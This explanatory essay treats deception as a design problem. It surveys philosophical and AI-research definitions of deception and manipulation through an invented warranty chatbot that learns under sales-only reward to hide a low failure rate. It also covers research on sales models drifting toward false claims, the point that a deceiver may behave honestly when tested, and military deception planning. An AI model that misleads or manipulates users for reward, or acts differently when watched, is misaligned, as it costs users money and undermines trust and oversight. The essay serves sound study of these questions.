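# Deception as a design problem: how AI systems produce targeted responses in observers

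## What does it mean to treat deception as a design problem?

To deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief. Philosophers who write about deception usually start with the deceiver and ask what that person knew, said and meant. A designer starts with the response they want, such as a customer buying or an enemy general holding back his tanks, and arranges what the target sees and hears until it happens. Treating deception as a design problem means seeing it as something built from parts for a purpose, and asking who built it and how well it works.

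This approach suits artificial intelligence (AI) particularly well. A chatbot that produces sales messages may have no intentions, but its messages still affect people, and a person or process shaped the messages to have those effects.

The *performance* is everything a system shows, including its words, voice, images, and the feelings and identity it appears to have. The *observer* is the real or simulated person the performance is aimed at. The *target response* is the belief, feeling or action the performance is meant to produce.

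### From performance to action

A performance works on an observer in stages. The observer notices some of it, comes to believe or feel something as a result, and then acts or holds back. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing. The smell is the performance, and the agent hopes that visitors will notice it, feel at home, and make an offer. This can fail at any stage. A visitor may have a cold and not smell the cookies, may suspect that the smell is covering up damp, or may feel at home but be unable to afford the house.

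*Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a U.S. Army field manual, describes deception in three steps: see, think, do. An enemy commander sees certain signs, draws a conclusion and gives an order. Planners work backward, first deciding what the commander should do, then what he would have to believe to do it, and then what to show him or hide from him. The Army warns them that a plan has failed if it convinces the enemy of something but no useful decision follows.

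For someone who works backwards from the action they want an observer to take, true material is as good as false material if it prompts that action. True statements are often safer, since nobody can later show that they were false.

Armies and stage magicians treated deception as a craft long before AI, and designers of computer interfaces later did too. In *Deception and Magic in Collaborative Interaction* (2010), the computer scientists Marshall, Benford and Pridmore argued that deception is a legitimate design strategy for entertainment, and built a version of the three-cups trick to study it. A computer appeared to follow a bead under the shuffled cups, but it tracked only the cups. The magician moved the bead by hand while the participant was looking at the screen, then pressed a secret key to make the computer display the right answer. Ten of the 17 participants concluded that the computer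 had been better than they were at following the cups. A commercial example is the "roach motel", which Klenk also discusses, where a company makes cancelling a service so tiresome that customers give up and keep paying.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and lying

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Rational persuasion does this by giving reasons the person can inspect. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug explains the evidence and lets the patient weigh it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives a useful test: rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

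*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The same doctor might skip the evidence and make the patient feel guilty for causing so much trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics of this sort, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, and making people doubt their own judgment. People use several of these tactics openly. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager wants, for example. This is one reason philosophers disagree over whether manipulation has to be hidden. They also disagree over whether it has to be intended or harmful.

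People can deceive others without words, for example by wearing a wedding ring when they aren't married, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out. But an attempt to deceive is only deception if someone comes away with a false belief.

*Lying* is narrower than deception because it requires a statement, and wider because it doesn't have to succeed. On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. A man who knows that his car has a faulty transmission and tells a buyer that it works beautifully is lying, even if the buyer doesn't believe him. Whether he has deceived the buyer also depends on what happens in the buyer's mind, and a designer cares about that effect on the observer.

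People can deceive without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies *paltering*, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It describes a recruiter who receives more than 100 applications, interviews the ten best candidates and finds that only one, Claire, can do the job. While negotiating terms, the recruiter tells Claire that there is great demand for the position, that more than 100 people applied, and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. All of this is true, but it leads Claire to believe that several other people could take the job tomorrow, and she negotiates on that basis.

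Paltering differs from just keeping quiet. Had Claire remarked that there must be many other qualified candidates, and had the recruiter let the remark pass, Rogers and colleagues would call it a lie by omission. (Philosophers who hold to the traditional definition would not call it a lie, since a lie requires a statement. They would agree that silence can deceive.)

Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation. This classification works for most cases, though much manipulation, like the estate agent's cookies, involves no false belief.

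### An invented example: the warranty assistant

The following case is invented. An online shop sells an electronic device, and its chat assistant offers every buyer a £60 warranty. The assistant earns a reward, in a sense explained below, each time a customer buys one. The customer reads in the chat that a repair costs £300, which is true. Nowhere in the chat does the customer read that only 2% of the devices ever fail. With that figure the sum is short:

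$$0.02 \times £300 = £6$$

The warranty costs £60, ten times the expected repair bill of £6. A cautious person might reasonably pay more than £6 to avoid the risk of a £300 bill. But for a customer who considers only expected cost, £60 is a fair price only if one device in five breaks, because £60 is a fifth of £300.

A designer works through the chain in reverse, starting with the target response, which is the purchase. The customer will buy only if they think failures are fairly common or dread the £300 bill enough not to ask about the odds. Either way, the performance shows the repair price and leaves out the failure rate.

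The numbers are made up, but the gap between them is plausible. Abito and Salant (2018), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, analysed purchase records from a large American electronics retailer. The average television buyer who took an extended warranty paid $90 or more to insure against a 7% chance of losing at most $400, an expected loss of no more than $28. In an experiment with about 1,000 people, participants who had received no information put the chance of a television failing at around 14%, when the true figure was about 5%. Participants who learned the true rate first made a median offer for the warranty that was about half that of the uninformed group. Abito and Salant also estimated that warranty sales and profits would drop by more than 90% if every customer in the retailer's market used the true probabilities. That estimate comes from an economic model,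 not an actual market, but it suggests how much a seller's profit can depend on buyers not knowing the failure rate.

Those participants overestimated the failure rate before any seller had spoken to them. An assistant in a seller's position would only have to leave that false belief uncorrected. Many philosophers would count doing this on purpose as deception, because one can deceive a person by keeping them in a false belief they would otherwise have lost.

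Feelings may also drive the purchase. Huysentruyt and Read (2008), in *How Do People Value Extended Warranties?*, ran two field surveys and found that the best predictor of a purchase was the "peace of mind" that people expected from it. The decision depended on how bad the possible loss was, not how likely it was. If that is right, the £300 figure could by itself sell the warranty to a customer who has no view about failure rates. The shop has not deceived this customer, because she has formed no false belief, though one could still argue that it manipulated her. The chain therefore has to run through "belief or feeling".

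The two studies are slightly at odds, since the people in Abito and Salant's experiment clearly did respond to the probability once they had it. Perhaps people neglect a probability unless someone tells them what it is, though there is little evidence for this.

### How a language model works and learns

The assistant in the example runs on a *language model*, a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the model with software that runs it on an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its internal numbers, usually billions of them, to improve its predictions.

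A *prompt* is the text the model receives as input. It contains the customer's question and usually standing instructions from the company, which the customer never sees. Changing the prompt changes the model's replies.

Further training changes the model itself. In *fine-tuning*, a developer takes a model that already writes fluently and trains it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as chats by the shop's most successful salespeople, so that its replies come to resemble them. *Reinforcement learning* doesn't require such examples. The model produces a reply, a person or a program gives it a score, called the *reward*, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

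For the warranty assistant, the reward is 1 if the customer buys and 0 if not. This is an *outcome-only reward*, which depends on whether the target response occurred, not on how. Suppose, again with invented figures, that replies vary more or less by chance early in training. Some give both the repair price and the failure rate, and 50 of every 1,000 customers who receive them buy. Others give only the repair price, and 200 of every 1,000 buy. The average reward is 0.05 for the first kind of reply and 0.20 for the second, so training pushes the model towards the second. The reward calculation includes neither the failure rate nor whether the reply is honest.

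### Three places a design can come from

The shop could have arrived at the same message by other routes, and it matters which one it took.

In the oldest route, a person plans the effect. A copywriter knows about the 2%, expects that mentioning it would ruin sales, writes the line about the £300 repair and cuts the rest. The assistant only delivers the text. The copywriter has already thought through the whole chain from performance to purchase, as a magician or a military planner does with a deception.

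Alternatively, a person can instruct a model to achieve the effect. The person can specify the methods or leave them to the model, and Akbulut and colleagues tested both approaches with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, they gave the model a goal hidden from the participant and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but no techniques, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A shop manager who types "sell as many warranties as you can" is closer to the second condition, because the manager chooses the result and the model chooses the methods. However, the manager's prompt includes no such warning.

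A training process can also produce the effect without anyone having planned it. Even quite simple software can do this. Klenk describes automated A/B testing, in which a program shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and then adopts whichever does best. That version may contain a manipulative trick like the roach motel, even though the site's owner only wanted more sales and never looked at how the page increased them.

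In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) set up something similar with language models. Two models wrote sales pitches for real products from Amazon listings. For each product, 20 simulated customers (another language model playing different characters) chose between two pitches, and El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the pitches that the majority preferred. They never asked for false claims, yet the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% in one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% in the other. Both increases are small, especially the second, and the customers were simulated. But an increase is what one would expect if some false claims help sell products and the selection doesn't penalize them.

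A customer who reads that a repair costs £300 cannot tell whether the sentence came from a copywriter who meant to mislead her, a manager who may have preferred not to know it was misleading, or an AI system's training. If it came from training, nobody may ever have had the omission in mind.

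## Can a machine deceive or manipulate without intending to?

If training alone produced the warranty message, nobody deceived the customer under the traditional definition of deception. The philosopher James Mahon gives that definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A copywriter who hides the 2% failure rate so that customers will overestimate the risk fits this definition. A program that omits the figure because replies without it earned more reward doesn't seem to, although the customer reads the same words, forms the same false belief and pays the same £60.

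Several researchers have tried to write a definition that also covers the program. Some keep intention but redefine it so that one can identify it from a system's behaviour. Others drop intention and look at who gains from the false belief, or at what happens to the observer.

### Where the traditional definition strains

The word "intentionally" is meant to exclude accidents. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. In another, she wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul both times without deceiving him.

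By contrast, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and T. D. Feehan held that deception can be unintentional. Their definition covers anyone who causes or allows another person to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or go without a true one. The warranty assistant easily meets that definition, but so do Steffi and anyone who fails to correct a stranger's mistake.

Applying the traditional definition to a language model requires knowing what the model believed and intended. Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs or intentions at all. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that even if models do have them, one would still have to work out which ones a particular system had. People use introspection and a very long shared history to work out what others believe and intend, but neither helps much with a machine.

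Sometimes a human's intentions stand in for the machine's. A scammer who uses a model to write phishing emails intends the deception. But a political campaign might have a model write a separate text message to each voter, and some of those messages might contain false claims that nobody on the staff knew about, in which case no human intended the deception. The same is true of the warranty assistant if the shop asked only for sales.

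The definition's belief requirement is easier to relax than its intention requirement. Mahon discusses an amended version by the philosopher Thomas Carson, in which the deceiver need only *not believe* that the claim is true. This covers cases like that of Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and turns out to be wrong. A language model with no beliefs would meet Carson's condition automatically, so the main obstacle to saying that it deceives is the intention requirement.

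### Reading intention off an agent's choices

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) keeps the traditional definition but redefines the concepts in it by how agents behave. A structural causal game is a diagram of a situation with several agents. It shows what each agent can observe and choose, how those choices affect the world, and what each agent gains. Researchers can use it to work out what an agent would have done if something had been different.

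Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and then a target decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Suppose the target attacks anyone who retreats and leaves alone anyone who defends. A weak signaller then faces these payoffs:

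$$\text{defend: } 2 + 0 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{retreat: } 0 + 1 = 1$$

It defends, and the target acts as though it were strong. Now suppose the target was never going to attack:

$$\text{defend: } 2 + 0 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{retreat: } 2 + 1 = 3$$

If its safety were guaranteed, the weak signaller would retreat instead of defending, so preventing the attack must have been its reason for defending. This is what Ward and colleagues mean by intention. Similarly, they say an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it known the claim to be false.

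One agent then deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The deceiver intends to bring about the other's decision.
2. The other agent believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The deceiver does not believe the claim.

The definition excludes honest mistakes. If one submarine sends another the true location of a minefield over a noisy channel, the message may unintentionally cause a false belief. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time may also make a wrong call while believing it is right.

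The warranty assistant's customer has a false belief in the required sense, because she acts as though breakdowns were common and would not have bought the warranty had she known otherwise. The assistant sends the same reply whether the device breaks often or rarely, so it doesn't count as believing that breakdowns are common. To test the remaining condition, intention, suppose a customer is certain to buy whatever she reads. Under an outcome-only reward, every reply to her earns 1, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either its usual reply or an honest one. If there were also a tiny bonus for complete answers, the assistant would do best by giving the 2% figure to customers who were going to buy anyway and hiding it from the rest, so the sale would be its reason for hiding it.

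*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a formulation that handles the tie more easily. In this formulation, an agent intentionally causes the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its policy (its rule for choosing actions) over an alternative. The sale seems to qualify because nothing else favours the misleading reply.

It's less clear that the assistant is an agent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* counts a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A finished chatbot might keep quoting the £300 repair long after customers had stopped responding to it, and change only when the shop retrained it. In that case the whole training process adapts, and it would be odd, though perhaps not wrong, to say that it deceived the customer. Ward and colleagues also concede that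 behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

### Deception as a signal that pays

Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. An opossum that plays dead fools a predator, but the opossum's intentions can hardly explain this. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) explains that if deception requires intention, animals without advanced minds cannot deceive, yet deception seems to be widespread among animals. It quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who therefore defines deception as systematically sending misinformation and benefiting at the receiver's expense. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also adopts a definition without intent for a similar reason, since researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

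Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapted a definition from research on animal communication. On their version, deception occurs when

1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller, where Y can include the withholding of a signal;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant that X was the case; and
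3. X is not the case.

In the warranty chat, Y is a reply that gives the repair price but no failure rate, and X is that devices fail often enough to make £60 good value. Buying would be appropriate if X were true, but X is false. The assistant is rewarded for the purchase, so it deceives the customer. Unlike Skyrms, Kenton and colleagues don't require the receiver to lose anything. Under their definition, a companion chatbot that claims to have missed its user, and gets another visit as a result, could be deceptive even if the visit benefited the user.

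The benefit condition is meant to separate deception from error, but it's hard to say what benefits a chatbot. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking at the system's training objective, or at the goals we can infer from its behavior in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the training objective too narrow a standard, and thinks that inferring a system's goals raises most of the same problems as attributing preferences to machines. The training objective is enough for the warranty assistant, because the shop wrote it down.

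*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), develops the signalling account further. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the sender, if the action is rational given what the receiver believes as a result of the signal, and if that belief differs from what the *sender* believes. The survey presents this as a way to avoid attributing intentions to models. But the last condition still requires knowing what the model believes, which was half of the original problem.

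### Deception as an effect on the observer

Tarsney's definition doesn't mention the machine's goals or beliefs. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the beliefs of the person it addresses further from those she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. She is in semi-ideal conditions if she has been presented with all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

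These conditions are deliberately modest and don't guarantee that she understands the information, draws the right conclusion or reasons well. Tarsney wants testers to be able to put real people in something close to semi-ideal conditions and find out what they think, which would be impossible if the conditions required perfect rationality. He also asks what she would endorse for her *actual* situation. A fully informed customer has no reason to look up the failure rate, but she could still see that her less informed self should.

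With more invented numbers, one can measure the deception. Suppose that before the chat the customer thinks there is a 10% chance that her device will fail. The reply about the £300 repair raises this to 20%, and she buys the warranty. With all the published information in front of her, including the 2% figure, she would have said 2% and kept her money. Tarsney suggests measuring the distance between beliefs with a standard tool such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. If *q* is the probability she would endorse and *p* is the one she has, the divergence is

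$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With *q* at 0.02, the distance is about 0.05 before the chat and about 0.15 after it. The reply roughly tripled the distance, so it is deceptive about the failure rate. It is also manipulative about the purchase, because it led her to an option she would regard as worse than the one she would otherwise have taken.

Tarsney worries that it would be paternalistic to require only that people end up with true beliefs and make good choices. Under such a standard, a system could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to make people believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe, and this would not count as deceptive. The system's developers or regulators would also have to decide which beliefs are rational and which choices are good. Tarsney prefers to compare people's beliefs and choices with their own informed judgment.

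He also wants a stricter standard for AI than people apply to each other. Shoppers tolerate a carmaker that advertises one safety award and doesn't mention that a rival won a more credible one. They expect this and can allow for it. He doubts they could do the same with a system that tailors such half-truths to millions of people at once. He uses the definition to argue for disclosure rules and for AI systems that supply missing context.

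### Manipulation and the choice of a definition

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four properties, or axes, from which one could build a definition of manipulation, and explain the problems with each. They don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram, this means a path runs from the system's actions, through some change in a person, to its reward. For the warranty assistant, the path runs through the customer's decision to buy. However, a system may fail to act on an incentive, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

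Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. There is no agreed way to measure this. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent also has a problem, because it would count a system as a manipulator for using a harmful tactic once while trying actions at random.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they noticed anything is unreliable, partly because being asked prompts them to say yes. It's also unclear which fact has to be hidden for the influence to count as covert. The warranty customer knows that she is talking to a shop's chatbot, but she probably doesn't know that its training rewarded sales.

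*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. People often change their minds without a machine's influence, so not every change counts as harm. Some proposals estimate how a person would have developed without the system, but someone still has to decide what counts as being without it and whether that development would have been better.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. If a person knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it, they would call it persuasion, and if she knows about it but doesn't agree, they would call it coercion. Tarsney and Klenk both reject this view. Tarsney points to advertisements and political messages, which can manipulate people who know what is going on. Klenk points to the roach motel, whose victims are often fully aware of why cancelling takes so long. Carroll and colleagues could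 reply that the roach motel is closer to coercion.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by the *process* of influence. A system's output is manipulative if

1. it is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour;
2. it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and
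3. it does so in ways likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output shares the first condition, but works by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. For example, someone might use good reasons to persuade a person to give a child a nutritious meal that the child turns out to be allergic to. The outcome is harmful even though the persuasion was sound. They also admit that one message can mix the two kinds of influence, as when a fitness coach cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about his body.

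Klenk argues that choosing a definition of manipulation is a design decision, because engineers will build whatever the definition requires. Suppose the warranty shop promises a "non-manipulative" assistant. If manipulation means hidden influence, the shop could add a notice that the assistant was rewarded for sales during training and change nothing else. Klenk dislikes this result because it leaves customers responsible for resisting manipulation. If manipulation requires an intention to trick someone, the shop only has to make sure that none of its staff has that intention, and the assistant passes unchanged.

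A very broad definition also has drawbacks. For safety's sake, Kenton and colleagues count an influence as manipulation if it benefits the AI and works by bypassing a person's deliberation, giving them a faulty mental state, or putting them under pressure. Klenk objects that designers would then need different remedies for different kinds of manipulation, and that the definition also covers innocent influence. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too broad.

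Klenk's own proposal is the *indifference criterion*. Influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. "Aim" here can mean a function, so the criterion applies to software that has no intentions. To test for manipulation, Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. An assistant built to help customers decide would have mentioned the 2%. To avoid manipulation under this criterion, the shop would have to change what it rewards, and a notice would not be enough. Klenk acknowledges that generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by nature under this criterion, and the word would then no longer separate good uses from bad ones.

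### The warranty assistant under each account

The accounts differ most clearly over two assistants. The first is the trained assistant, which leaves out the published 2% failure rate and so moves the customer's estimate from 10% to 20%. The second only answers questions and earns nothing from sales. It passes on a 20% failure rate from an outdated product sheet, and the customer believes the figure and buys the same warranty.

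| Account | Trained assistant omits the 2% | Informing assistant gives a mistaken 20% | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (traditional definition) | Not deception, unless the system has intentions | Not deception | Intention and belief |
| Ward and colleagues | Probably deception | Not deception | Whether the sale explains the choice of reply |
| Kenton and colleagues (signalling) | Deception | Not deception | Benefit to the sender |
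| Tarsney | Deceptive and manipulative | Deceptive and manipulative | Effect on beliefs and choices |
| Carroll and colleagues | Incentive and harm; probably covert; intent unclear | Harm only | No single test |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Probably manipulative | Manipulative if read literally | How the output persuades |
| Klenk | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Whether the reply's function is to reveal reasons |

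The traditional definition of deception and Ward and colleagues' version both require intention, but they classify the trained assistant differently because they define intention differently. The traditional definition treats intention as a state of mind, which the assistant may well lack, while Ward and colleagues treat it as a pattern in how choices respond to circumstances, which software can have.

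Tarsney's account is almost alone in counting the mistaken assistant as deceptive or manipulative. On Ward and colleagues' account, the assistant believes its figure, because it would have given a different one if the sheet had been different. On the signalling account it gains nothing from the sale, and on Klenk's its function is to inform. Tarsney considers only the effect on the customer, who is just as misled as before and loses just as much money.

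The answers are least settled under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions. They define rational persuasion as giving relevant facts, and don't require a persuader to give *all* of them, so quoting the £300 repair price qualifies. But quoting a frightening bill without giving the odds plausibly exploits a mental shortcut, so the trained assistant's reply seems to fit the definitions of both rational persuasion and manipulation. The mistaken 20% figure misrepresents information and makes the customer's decision worse, so a literal reading counts an honest mistake as manipulation, which is hard to accept.

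The verdicts also shift with small changes in what the customer already believes. Suppose she already thinks that one device in five fails, which Abito and Salant's experiment suggests may be the more common case. The reply then doesn't change her belief. Under Tarsney's definition, a reply deceives only if it moves a belief away from the informed one, so this reply no longer deceives her about the failure rate, though it still manipulates her if it causes her to buy. The signalling definition handles this case better because it covers withheld signals.

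Or suppose that she would have bought the warranty for peace of mind even if she had known the 2% figure, and would have stood by the decision. Tarsney would then not call the reply manipulative with respect to the purchase. Klenk still would, because the assistant would have sent it whether or not it helped her decide. Klenk seems right about the assistant, because the shop built one that doesn't take her reasons into account. Tarsney seems right about the customer, because the reply happened to do her no harm.

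### Can these definitions tell deception from a mistake?

The philosopher Tom-Felix Thormann thinks the mistaken assistant exposes a general weakness in definitions of deception that don't refer to anything like beliefs or desires inside the deceiving system. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026) calls these definitions "behavioural" and argues that they can't reliably separate deception from error.

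In Thormann's main example, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday. She tells John to hurry so that they won't be late for their Tuesday seminar. John laughs at her for getting the day wrong, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it's Tuesday. Mary has made a mistake, but her statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition because it moved John away from what he would have believed with the right information.

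Adding a benefit condition doesn't help. Thormann also considers Leonard Dung's definition, under which a system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs and does so because those beliefs serve its goals. John's false belief serves Mary's goal of stopping him from laughing at her. The same example is also a problem for Kenton and colleagues, who introduced their benefit condition to exclude errors. The condition excludes errors only when they don't benefit the system. If the shop started rewarding the mistaken assistant for each sale, its outdated 20% would count as deception, even though it was telling people the same thing as before.

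Thormann gives a similar case for language models. Suppose there is no seahorse emoji, but people in several internet forums insist there is. A model trained on those forums represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks about the emoji, the model responds that it exists and links to a forum post. The user now has a false belief, but the model has passed on the best information it had.

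To solve this, Thormann looks for simpler relatives of belief and desire, which he calls *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*. A g-belief that *p* and a g-desire for *q* are internal states that together produce behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. Changing either state changes the behaviour. The states must also exist because they have this effect, whether a designer put them there or training selected them. A thermostat has g-beliefs and g-desires only about temperature, and a table has none at all.

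A system strategically deceives someone if it meets three conditions. It must cause them to believe a false claim, or keep them from believing the truth. It must g-believe that the claim is false. And it must behave as it does because it g-desires that they believe the claim and g-believes that its behaviour will make them believe it. The seahorse model doesn't qualify, because it g-believes what it says. The warranty assistant doesn't qualify either if it has merely learned to send everybody the same profitable sentence. Adjusting its reply to what each customer seemed to believe would be evidence of strategic deception.

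Tarsney had answered this kind of worry two years earlier, arguing that a system that can persuade consumers to buy a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". This is surely right for the customer, who pays £60 either way. Thormann agrees about the danger, but argues that his definition better identifies the systems that pose it. A system that tracks what other people believe can adapt its deception to each of them, whereas one that only produces occasional falsehoods, or a single fixed misleading sentence, will fail more often. Tarsney allows that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances, and that its internal states could therefore matter for predicting risk.

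Thormann also grants that Tarsney was defining deceptive *statements*, not strategic deception, so they disagree less than it first appears. The cause of a false statement also matters for fixing it. Updating the product sheet fixes the assistant that quotes 20%. But forcing the trained assistant to stop mentioning the £300 repair might only lead the next round of training to produce another misleading sentence, because the reward that favoured the first one remains.

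Observers may be able to tell these cases apart without looking inside the system. Chen and colleagues propose three observable signs that a falsehood is strategic. The system produces it more often when doing so benefits the system, it recurs and grows stronger over time in similar situations, and controlled experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do in ways that benefit the system. The warranty shop could test its assistant on a second device that fails 30% of the time. At that rate the expected repair bill is £90, so mentioning the failure rate would help sell a £60 warranty. If the assistant reports the failure rate for the second device but omits it for the first, ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission.

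That experiment uses only behaviour, which counts against a strong reading of Thormann's objection. But it needs many replies under varied conditions, so a definition that examines one statement at a time could not use it. Thormann could also say that selective disclosure matters because it is evidence of g-beliefs and g-desires. He warns that a skilled deceiver might behave just like an honest system whenever someone tests it, in which case one would have to look inside it. According to his review, researchers have found patterns of activity in language models that track whether a statement is true, patterns that the models need in order to lie on request, and patterns that track what a character in a story believes. Nobody has yet shown that a model represents how its *own* reply will affect a listener's beliefs, and that this representation drives a deceptive reply.

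### Who decides what counts as "all relevant information"?

Tarsney's definition avoids questions about the machine's mind, but it requires someone to choose the information that puts a person in semi-ideal conditions. That choice can determine whether the machine's output counts as deceptive or manipulative.

The word "available" causes a problem. The example assumed that the 2% failure rate was published, but a real shop might keep its repair records private. The customer in semi-ideal conditions would then see only public reviews and complaints, which might well suggest a much higher rate, since people whose devices work seldom write about them. A reply that led her to believe the rate was 20% might even bring her closer to what she would endorse. A seller could thus avoid being counted as deceptive by keeping the 2% figure secret, which can't be what Tarsney wants. One could repair the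 definition by including whatever the system's operator knows, but testers would then need access to the operator's records.

Deciding what is relevant is harder. For the warranty, most people would include the failure rate, the repair price and whatever the manufacturer's guarantee already covers. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to include the shop's profit margin or research on how people misjudge small risks, and a customer might decide differently depending on what is included. Tarsney rejected an objective standard because it would let developers and regulators promote their own beliefs and values, but whoever selects the material for semi-ideal conditions gets some of that power back. Including everything would not solve this, because nobody can read everything, and the public internet contains the seahorse forums as well as the correct list of emojis.

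Tarsney's standard has another odd result, because semi-ideal conditions don't guarantee good reasoning. Some people would read all the evidence on vaccines, think about it for weeks and still conclude that vaccines are dangerous. By his standard, an accurate statement that reassured such a person would be deceptive, because it would move her away from the belief she would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney can accept this as a consequence of not letting machines decide what people ought to believe. Most readers will still find it strange to call a true, clear and complete statement deceptive because the person hearing it would reason badly about the evidence.

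The rival accounts also require a judge. Under the traditional definition, Ward and colleagues' version and the signalling account, someone has to decide whether the observer's belief is false. Carroll and colleagues' account requires someone to decide what would have counted as harmless. They mention that the judge's role could be reduced by asking people in advance how they would like to be influenced (for instance, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month) and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. They add that platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers.

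How much this matters depends on the question. For a warranty, the relevant facts are few, and Abito and Salant's experiment, in which some participants learned the true failure rate, already comes close to Tarsney's test. But Tarsney estimates that testing a whole model would take thousands of hours of human work, because it means comparing what people believe before they read its output, after they read it, and after a thorough look at the evidence. If the output is a political message about immigration or taxes, the testers would first have to agree on what a thorough look at the evidence includes, and they would probably disagree along the same lines as voters.

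## How is a deception planned backwards from the response it should produce?

Several accounts of deception depend on why a system produced a message, which can be hard to establish for a trained system. An explicit plan leaves less doubt because it records the response the planner wanted and the reasoning behind each part of the performance.

### Do, think, see

A worked example in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024), a doctrine manual, follows the same backward order as the U.S. Army manual. A commander is about to attack along a position called Line BRAVO and wants a decisive advantage in strength there. The plan runs as follows:

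1. The enemy should keep his reserve force where it is from the third day of the operation to the sixth.
2. Only the enemy commander, a fictional Colonel Doe, can make that decision, so he is the target.
3. Doe will hold the reserve back if he thinks that nothing immediately threatens his main force.
4. He will think so if his side sees no troops ready to attack near its defensive line.
5. There are tanks ready to attack there, so the commander has them camouflaged.

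Doe learns what is on the ground through what planners call a *conduit*, a chain of sensors, analysts and staff officers, any of which may drop or change information. The chain also takes time. If his analysts need two days to turn aerial photographs into a report, the tanks must be out of sight by the first day for Doe to act on their absence by the third. Planners must also deal with anything that contradicts the story, such as fuel trucks driving into an apparently empty wood.

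A deception can fail because the target doesn't notice it, doesn't believe it, thinks it's irrelevant or misunderstands it. It can also fail when the target believes all of it but can't do what the planner wanted. According to the Marine Corps, most deceptions neither completely fail nor completely succeed.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

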